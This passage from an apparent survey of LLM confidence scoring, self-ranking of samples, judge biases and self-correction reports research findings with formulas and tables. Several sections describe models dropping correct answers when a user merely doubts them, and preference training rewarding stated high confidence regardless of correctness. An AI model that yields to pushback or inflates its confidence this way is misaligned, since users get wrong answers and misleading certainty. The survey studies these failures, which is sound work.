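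P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold, while the other two methods work with any model. All three need little extra computation if the model has just written the response. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) estimates the addition at about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of output.

In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, P(True) was usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions, but less on programming and math. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own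 samples may lie close to the boundary between what it accepts and what it rejects.

With all three methods, the model reads the whole response before rating it, so length and tone can influence the score, unlike in a majority vote.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

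ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|,

where N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

A well-calibrated model may still fail to rank the responses to a single question, which is what a selector needs it to do. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it reports 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one, its ECE is zero, but all the responses to a question tie. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a selector that breaks ties at random is right half the time, the same as a single sample. If the model instead reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one, its calibration is very poor,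 with an ECE of 0.485, but the selector finds a right answer whenever there is one among the samples.

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured both properties with nine tuned models on four sets of reasoning questions, using 30 responses per question. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong response to the same question, they counted how often the right one had the higher score. They also used each score to weight a vote over ten responses, and calculated how many responses a plain majority vote would need to match it.

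| Score | ECE after rescaling | Right response scored higher | Plain votes needed to match ten weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Average token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

P(True) was the most useful score for choosing between responses, and the best-calibrated score was the least useful. But P(True) still ranked the wrong response at least as high as the right one in more than a third of the pairs. Self-certainty did about as well in tests by Zhou and colleagues, which used other models. With ten responses, weighting the vote by P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% relative to a plain vote.

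Each response's weight in this vote is proportional to exp(c/T), where c is its confidence score. A large T gives an ordinary vote, and a T close to zero returns the most confident response. P(True) scores tend to be close together, so they need a small T to make a difference. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model and type of score on a tenth of the questions, which requires knowing the correct answers to those questions. When they used the raw P(True) scores as weights, a plain vote needed only 14.8 responses to match ten weighted ones.

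They also asked two people to look for signs of poor reasoning in 90 responses, without knowing the scores or the correct answers. The raters found such signs in 67% of the responses the model had rated low relative to others on the same question, and in 33% of those it had rated high. Low scores were associated with skipped calculations and with answers that were not among the options, but not strongly with wavering between options.

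P(True) does not always predict correctness better than other scores. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that the correlation with correctness was 0.19 for P(True), 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement among samples. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

### Ties at the top of the scale

Stated confidence often fails to separate responses because models use only a few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the replies. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42.1% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

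Suppose each response to a question has a 68.4% chance of having a stated confidence of 100. Among four responses, at least two then tie for the highest confidence 90% of the time. With many samples, the selector picks at random among the responses marked 100, and each of these is only 1/0.684, or about 1.5, times as likely to be returned as with a single sample. The KL divergence from the policy stays below 0.4 however many samples one draws, so the ties limit both overoptimization and improvement. Ties give less protection when the model usually states 95, because with enough samples a rare response marked 100 will appear and be selected.

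*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) argues that such clustering is worse than poor calibration, because the order of the responses is lost when the model writes the number. Rescaling the numbers afterwards cannot restore that order.

Dai and Wang found that confidence stated from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers slightly better than confidence stated from 0 to 100. On a measure that equals one when confidence captures all the available information, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 with the 0–100 scale and 0.95 with the 0–20 scale. Limiting the range to 60–100 did not spread out the replies, which stayed near the top. P(True) rarely produces ties because it is a probability, not a written number.

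### How preference training raises confidence

Reinforcement learning shifts probability toward the responses with the highest reward, which makes a model's answer probabilities more extreme. Kadavath and colleagues found that one preference-trained model looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. The same adjustment to P(True) would make the scores less extreme without changing their order, so a selector would return the same response.

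Stated confidence also rises after preference training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on commonsense questions, before and after this training. The ratings were spread over the scale beforehand and clustered near the top afterwards.

To find out why, they attached random confidence scores to pairs of responses in which people had preferred one. Reward models consistently preferred a response with a score of 7 to 10 over the same response with a score of 0 to 3. That preference is reasonable for a good response, but the models also showed it for responses that people had rejected. When the response people preferred had the low score and the rejected one had the high score, the models chose the rejected response much more often than they did without scores.

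This preference can carry a reward model's bias into a selection method that no longer uses one. Suppose a high confidence number adds 2β to a response's reward, whether or not the response is right. By the formula for the ideal trained policy, training multiplies the odds of writing a high number by e², about 7.4. If the model originally wrote "95%" after 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and some fixed lower number otherwise, it now writes "95%" after 92% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong response, a selector that picks the higher number and breaks ties at random now chooses the right one 63% of the time, down from 70%, because the two numbers tie more often.

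This cannot be the whole explanation. Leng and colleagues also trained Llama and Mistral models with an ordinary reward model on prompts that never asked for a confidence score. The models' stated confidence still became less calibrated and worse at separating right from wrong answers. A more general preference for confident wording could have caused that.

Their remedies change the reward. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On GSM8K, this lowered the Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training and raised its accuracy by 2.7. The other remedy computes the reward as

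r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence then pays off only when the response scores above average. Neither remedy needs correct answers, but both train the model to state high confidence in whatever the reward model likes. If the reward model overrates long responses, selecting by the repaired confidence would favor them too.

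### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, studied base and tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They first measured calibration on MMLU from the probabilities the models gave the four options. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. It rose to 0.22 when the tuned models received the question in their chat format, which marks who wrote each message. Tuning included training on example answers as well as preference training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of preference training.

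They then asked the tuned models to rate each of the four options in turn, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared as their own reply.

| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answer (points) | ECE, model's answer | ECE, user's answer | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
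| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

The size of the effect varied widely. For confidence stated as a percentage, it was 1.5 points with the larger Llama model and 35.4 with the larger Qwen model. GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, at 7.6 points for P(True) and 22.2 for confidence stated in phrases. The effect also appeared on questions without answer options, including GSM8K, where the average P(True) gap was 19.5 points.

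Only one of the four options is correct, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This takes no training and lowers the ECE for every method. But three-quarters of the answers in this test are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence tends to improve calibration. A constant confidence of 25% would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, of 0.1875. Even with the recommended prompt, P(True) had a lower Brier score than that for only two of the six models.

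The boost differed between samples, so it could change which one is selected. It was largest for wrong answers that received almost no confidence when attributed to the user but as much as 60% when attributed to the model itself. This narrows the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. The remedy might widen it again, but the experiment measured calibration and did not test selection among samples.

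The remedy helped, at least when the user only asked for a rating, even though a sycophantic model might be expected to approve of answers that seem to come from the user. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a harder case, comparing confidence signals before and after a user argued for an answer. Before the persuasion, stated confidence hardly separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.564, while likelihood and P(True) were both near 0.85. Afterward, stated confidence rose to 0.729 and likelihood fell to 0.630. The ECE of likelihood nearly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.41, while that of P(True) barely changed, so P(True) seems to stay better calibrated than likelihood under pressure. Stated confidence was too low in this test, averaging 28% when accuracy was 59%, which shows that models are not always overconfident.

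### Earlier evidence for stated confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reached the more favorable conclusion that tuned models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could often state confidence that was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. The table gives ChatGPT's ECE on two sets of factual questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

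| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Confidence stated in a later reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Highest confidence among four stated guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

These results look so unlike the 2026 results because the two studies used different methods, though both found that tuning harms calibration. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities within tuned models, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared tuned models with their base versions. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's preferred answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including three wrong ones that the model might never have chosen.

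The models and measurements also differed. Most models in the 2023 study were closed, and the advantage of stated confidence was much less consistent for the open Llama-2-70B-Chat. Tian and colleagues could not access the closed models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten samples per question. The scores they compared with stated confidence were therefore coarser than scores computed directly from an open model.

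The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to choosing among finished responses, because there the model rates an answer it has already given. Most of stated confidence's advantage over answer probability disappears in that row, and on SciQ stated confidence is worse. Better calibration did not always mean better ranking. On SciQ, confidence stated along with the answer had a lower ECE than answer probability but was slightly worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. These rankings also compare answers to different questions.

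### Training a model to state truthful confidence

If preference training distorts stated confidence, further training might repair it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

z − (q − z)²,

where z is one if the answer is right and zero otherwise. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out to

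p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest chance p of being right and stating a confidence q equal to p. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% confidence, and 0.40 if it states 100%.

If the reward were only the squared penalty, the model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can bring this problem back, because an answer with an even chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer.

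This training needs the correct answer to every training question. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with training for correctness alone, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy was about a point lower. On six other tests, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

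They also used the trained model's confidence to choose among its samples. Averaged over seven tests, picking the response with the highest stated confidence became more accurate with more samples. A confidence-weighted vote beat this method, a plain vote, and selection by likelihood. Calibration training can therefore make stated confidence useful for selection, although the best results also relied on agreement among the samples.

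The same labels could instead train a separate classifier, in effect a reward model for correctness. When Damani and colleagues trained on math, the classifier separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The model's confidence did better on unfamiliar kinds of questions, at 0.60 against 0.55. Adding a short warm-up on examples of reasoning about uncertainty made the model's confidence do as well as the classifier on math, but reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects.

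Calibration training also works poorly for confidence values that the model almost never writes. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples, and they prove that the push toward or away from a number is at most proportional to the model's probability of writing it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The final model still ranked responses better than the original on math tests, with an AUROC of 82% against 72%.

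To solve this, they first teach the model to state a wider range of confidence levels. For each training question, they sample 50 responses, check each against the correct answer, and set its target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. Whenever a question has both right and wrong responses, their targets differ by 50 points, and a selector needs such a gap to choose between them. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target, but learns the reasoning only from correct ones.

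When the same reinforcement learning started from this model, ECE on math was 8.6% instead of 14.5%, and AUROC was 86% instead of 82%. On general questions, ECE fell from 31% to 18% and AUROC rose from 69% to 71%. These AUROC figures pool responses to different questions, so part of the gain may come from recognizing hard questions. Wang and colleagues used the improved confidence to decide when to withhold an answer and which model to send a question to. Both uses depend on comparing questions rather than responses to the same question.

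## A model ranking its own samples

A developer can have the model judge its own samples directly instead of comparing their confidence scores. The model can score each sample, compare samples in pairs, or read all of them in one prompt and pick the best or most consistent. These procedures need very different numbers of model calls.

| Procedure | Calls for N samples | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
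| Score each sample once | N | 16 | 128 |
| Compare every pair once | N(N − 1)/2 | 120 | 8,128 |
| Compare a chosen set of 2N pairs | 2N | 32 | 256 |
| Score random groups of four once | N/4 | 4 | 32 |
| Read all samples in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating a procedure M times and averaging the results multiplies the number of calls by M. Putting more samples in each prompt reduces the number of calls, but it does not always reduce computation proportionally, because the prompts are longer.

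A model that scores solutions separately has no common reference for its ratings, so an 8 and a 7 are hard to compare. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model rate two solutions side by side from 1 to 10, and gives a win more weight when the ratings are further apart. To avoid comparing every pair, it first gives each solution a minimum number of opponents, then matches solutions with similar results. On code and math tests, this method beat separate scoring by up to 10%.

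Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found that a simpler method often works better. It splits the samples into random groups of four, has the model score the samples in each group together, and reshuffles them for the next round. With 128 samples, its peak accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the better older method's on competition math and puzzles, and about equal on code.

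### Picking an answer and producing one

People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is true of language models by having 14 models choose the best of their own samples and comparing each choice with a random pick from the same set. In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random pick. On GSM8K, Llama-2-70B-Chat's choices were 36.6% accurate, against 42.5% for random picks. The strongest models, such as GPT-4-turbo, usually did slightly better than random.

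Those models are now old, and what the prompt asks for may matter as much as the model. GPT-3.5-turbo was used both in this experiment and in Chen and colleagues' tests of universal self-consistency. On GSM8K, asking it for the best response raised accuracy over a random pick from 75.3% to 76.4%, while asking it for the most consistent response raised accuracy from 68.5% to 77.8%. The second set of samples was drawn at a higher temperature, so it probably had more variety and left more room for improvement. A majority vote on those samples reached 78.5%, which suggests that the model was mostly approximating a vote. If so, it also tends to choose a wrong answer when most samples share the same mistake.

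Universal self-consistency is more useful where no vote is possible. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of PaLM 2-L answers rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. Results kept improving with more samples on that test and on database queries, but the gains stopped after five samples on one summarization test, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because models struggle with long prompts and count imperfectly.

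### Checking every sample many times

Stronger models and more computation gave better results. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 responses per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro and had the same model check each one repeatedly. They chose the response with the highest average score and settled near-ties by comparing pairs of responses. The table shows the number of questions answered correctly.

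| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Self-verification did best on all four tests, though these are single runs and the AIME set is tiny. It can also pick out a correct answer that few responses give, which a vote cannot. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 responses gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. The correct response scored 98%, the most common wrong answer 36%, and the best-scoring wrong answer 76%.

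Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that had at least one correct sample but that the majority vote got wrong. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, even though a larger pool contains more wrong responses that could fool the judge. They argue that a larger pool is also more likely to contain a correct response that is clearly written, and that such responses are easier to verify. The scaling experiments checked each of 200 responses 50 times, which took 10,000 calls per question.

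### Why more checking stops helping

Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, grows faster than the judge's ability to find that sample. Buvanesh and colleagues found that this gap widened as they added samples for the tournament method. Even with their own grouping method, accuracy with 128 samples leveled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below coverage. They tested two small models, with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters.

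To explain the gap, they considered pairs of one wrong and one right response to the same question. Let p be the probability that the judge scores the wrong response at least as high as the right one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p).

They call the first term squared bias and the second variance. Averaging more ratings pushes p toward zero or one, so the variance disappears, but bias remains wherever p goes to one. Suppose the judge's ratings average 7.5 for the wrong response and 7.0 for the right one, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 2. The wrong response ranks higher 57% of the time with one rating each, and 96% of the time with the average of 100 ratings each. In this case, more ratings make the wrong choice more likely, as more votes do when the policy's most common answer is wrong.

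Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolated from their measurements to estimate that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grew. Showing the judge several responses at once produced less bias than scoring each one alone, but on code the bias rose again with groups of eight. *SETS* (2025) also found that repeated self-verification soon stops improving how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones.

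In some tests, self-ranking adds nothing to a vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how much of the improvement possible with perfect selection each method achieved. A single model that rated its own candidates from 0 to 10 achieved almost none of it on any test and sometimes made results worse, while agreement among different models achieved all of it on AIME 2024. A judge can also beat a vote by solving the question itself, rather than by ranking the samples. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates these two effects on video questions and reports a gain of 7.94 percentage points over voting on one test when the verifier was a different model. A judge that wrote the samples has less to gain from solving the question again, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

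### When self-preference can change the winner

The effect of self-preference, a judge's undue liking for its own responses, depends on whether that liking is the same for every sample. One can write the score of response i as

sᵢ = qᵢ + b + fᵢ + eᵢ,

where qᵢ is its quality, b is a bonus for text by the judge's own model, fᵢ is the judge's liking for particular features of the response, and eᵢ is random error. If every candidate comes from the same model, b cancels when the selector compares two scores. Repeated scoring averages out eᵢ. Only fᵢ can then make a worse response win.

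A uniform bonus cancels only if it doesn't raise any score past the top of the scale. In the rice example, if a judge would otherwise rate the short response 7 and the agreeable one 4, a bonus of 6 on a ten-point scale ties them at 10. The bonus also matters when the pool includes responses from other models, or when the selector accepts any response above a fixed score.

A model's preference for familiar text can vary among its own samples. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the choices of LLM judges with human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The paper's measure of self-preference is the difference, 0.52. Of the seven other judges, two clearly favored their own responses and three slightly underrated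 theirs.

They then examined perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the judge. Most of the judges tested favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and the effect was about as strong for responses the judges hadn't written as for their own. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so self-preference may be a side effect of familiarity. They could not include GPT-4 in this analysis because its token probabilities were unavailable.

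*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link among newer models. Judges from four model families saw responses from a smaller or larger model in their own family and from other families, but never their own. A response received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. In a regression, controlling for the probability the judge assigned to each response reduced this same-family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

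A model also assigns different probabilities to its own samples, so this favoritism can still affect how it ranks them. A judge with this bias partly repeats selection by likelihood, which tends to reward whatever preference training made more probable. However, both experiments compared responses from different models. The effect may be smaller among samples from a single model, because their probabilities are likely to be closer together.

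### How much measured self-preference is uncertainty

A judge often votes for its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the question, and it might have voted for another model's wrong answer too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this. It first measures how likely a judge is to vote for its own wrong answer over a better answer from a reference model. It then replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, keeps the reference answer, and measures again. It counts only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

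They applied the control while reproducing four earlier studies:

- Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had GPT models judge news summaries.
- Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used math, code and multiple-choice questions with verifiable answers.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used general instructions, translation and questions about misconceptions, with a panel of other models deciding which response was better.
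- Mahbub and Feng (2025) used reading comprehension and tested whether paraphrasing reduces the bias.

On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows some of the range. The third column gives the average probability that a judge votes for its own response when that response is worse, and the last column gives how much this exceeds the probability that it votes for another model's worse response.

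| Judge | Task | Own worse response | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |

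The bias persisted most often on translation and questions about misconceptions, where all the judges still favored their own answers significantly, and on MMLU, where 7 of 11 did. On math, it persisted for only 2 of 11, both large Qwen models. Those models made few mistakes, so the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on 20 problems. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably reduce the bias, and often increased it for Qwen models.

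The control also reverses a conclusion about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, the smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated its own responses by 41.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter model by only 2.1, so larger models looked fairer. In Roytburg's results on the same kind of instructions, the smallest model's bias disappears, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models still have biases of 9 and 12 points. The smallest model was apparently poor at judging any model's responses, including its own.

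The other model's wrong answer might be less persuasive than the judge's own, so some apparent self-preference would remain. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and the results were consistent but less precise.

When a model ranks its own samples, the discarded 89.6% is the larger problem. An inability to tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions still affects the ranking, whereas a uniform preference for its own text cancels out.

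### Evidence that the bias is real

More self-preference remains under other controls. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62.

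This design keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge, so writing better answers doesn't make a model appear to favor itself. It doesn't fully control for uncertainty, because a judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle of the list on average. That would look like self-preference if the other judges ranked the answer near the bottom, as they did with both Qwen models. Random ranking can't explain the largest gap, because the other judges already ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the middle. A judge may also value the kinds of evidence or detail that it includes in its own answers, and the design can't show whether that preference is mistaken. No comparison with doctors' judgments is available yet.

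Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paired responses that two other models had rated within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a designated response when both responses came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Of 20 models, eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias.

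The subtraction cannot remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either response in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that change with the order. If a judge favors long responses and writes long ones, that preference still counts as self-preference.

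That kind of preference is the most likely to affect a model's own samples, since they vary in length and style. Chen and Wang's team found that rewriting both responses in a single style cut the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues had the most biased judges choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced those judges' bias by an average of 31.5%. Neither remedy has been tested on samples from a single model.

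### Length, position and authorship

GPT-4 favors longer responses even when it wrote both candidates. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write concise, normal and detailed responses, then judge them. Detailed responses beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical responses raised its win rate against its own normal responses from 50% to 70.16%. But when the researchers lengthened a response by repeating it three times, the longer version lost. GPT-4 therefore rewarded additional information, not length alone. Some of that information may have made the responses better, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference was a mistake.

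In the medical experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, across all judges. Verification can also favor unnecessary steps. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied plans for structured workflows, where a verifier corrected some wrong majority choices but overturned more correct ones. The verifier added steps in 52.6% of its harmful changes and 27.8% of its helpful ones. Majority voting ignores response length, so adding a judge introduces a length bias that voting alone avoids.

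A judge's verdict can depend more on the order of the responses than on their content. In Awuni's experiment, judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order was reversed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Random indecision cannot explain rates above 50%, because if a judge chooses a given response with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Weak verifiers in *Selecting or Solving?* also relied on an answer's position instead of the video.

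Judging each pair in both orders and averaging cancels a pure preference for the first position, but it doubles the number of calls and produces a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, even if one response is better. Order seems to matter less when a model reads all its samples at once. Across five random orders, universal self-consistency's accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, although the selected responses could still have differed between orders.

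Hiding authorship does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the average gap fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. The judges were evidently responding more to the text than to the model's name. When a model ranks its own samples, the name can't distinguish them because they all have the same author.

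## A model re-checking its own answers

In re-checking, the model reads its own answer with a request to review it, then keeps, drops or replaces the answer. A selector that chooses among n samples can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the policy. Re-checking has no such limit, because the revision comes from a different prompt. For example, a policy that tells nearly every user to throw out the rice may advise eating it after a user replies "Are you sure?"

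A model asked to re-check its answer may change it because it found an error, but it may also abandon a correct answer only because the request implied a mistake. This second behavior is called sycophantic self-correction. Preference training can encourage it by making the model more likely to agree with users.

### Repairs and damage

Let p be the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that re-checking repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

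(1 − p)c − pd.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly (p = 0.8), and re-checking corrects 30% of its wrong answers (c = 0.3) but spoils 10% of its right ones (d = 0.1). The corrections add 6 percentage points and the damage removes 8, so accuracy falls by 2 points even though the model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Re-checking raises accuracy only if p is below c/(c + d), which is 75% here. If both rates stayed the same in every round, repeated re-checking would move accuracy toward 75% from any starting point.

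A model that changes its answers in response to doubt, without being able to tell which are wrong, changes right and wrong answers at the same rate. Every right answer it changes becomes wrong, but a wrong answer may be replaced by another wrong one. If a third of the replacements for wrong answers are right, the model loses accuracy whenever its initial accuracy p is above 0.25. At p = 0.8, it would have to change wrong answers at more than 12 times the rate of right ones to gain accuracy.

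These calculations assume that the model re-checks every answer. But users may challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, which would make a challenge evidence of an error. If they challenge wrong answers three times as often, a model with 80% accuracy is right on only 57% of the challenged questions. With the same c and d, re-checking those answers raises accuracy on them by about 7 points.

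### Early tests

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticize the answer and answer again. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

| Model and test | First answer | After one re-check | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
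| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop re-checking, which sets d to zero. Under that condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. One re-check takes three model calls, and using those calls for a majority vote works better. On GSM8K, a vote of three raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

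Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of doubt more directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They replied to five AI assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes switched to wrong answers even when they had stated high confidence in the right ones.

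Models change their answers more often when the challenge is stronger. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim from the user changed 15 to 34%. Small models can be much less stable. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir, 2026), two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters replaced about 42% of their right answers with wrong ones under pushback and corrected about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy unless the model's initial accuracy is below about 24%.

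### Room to reason after a challenge

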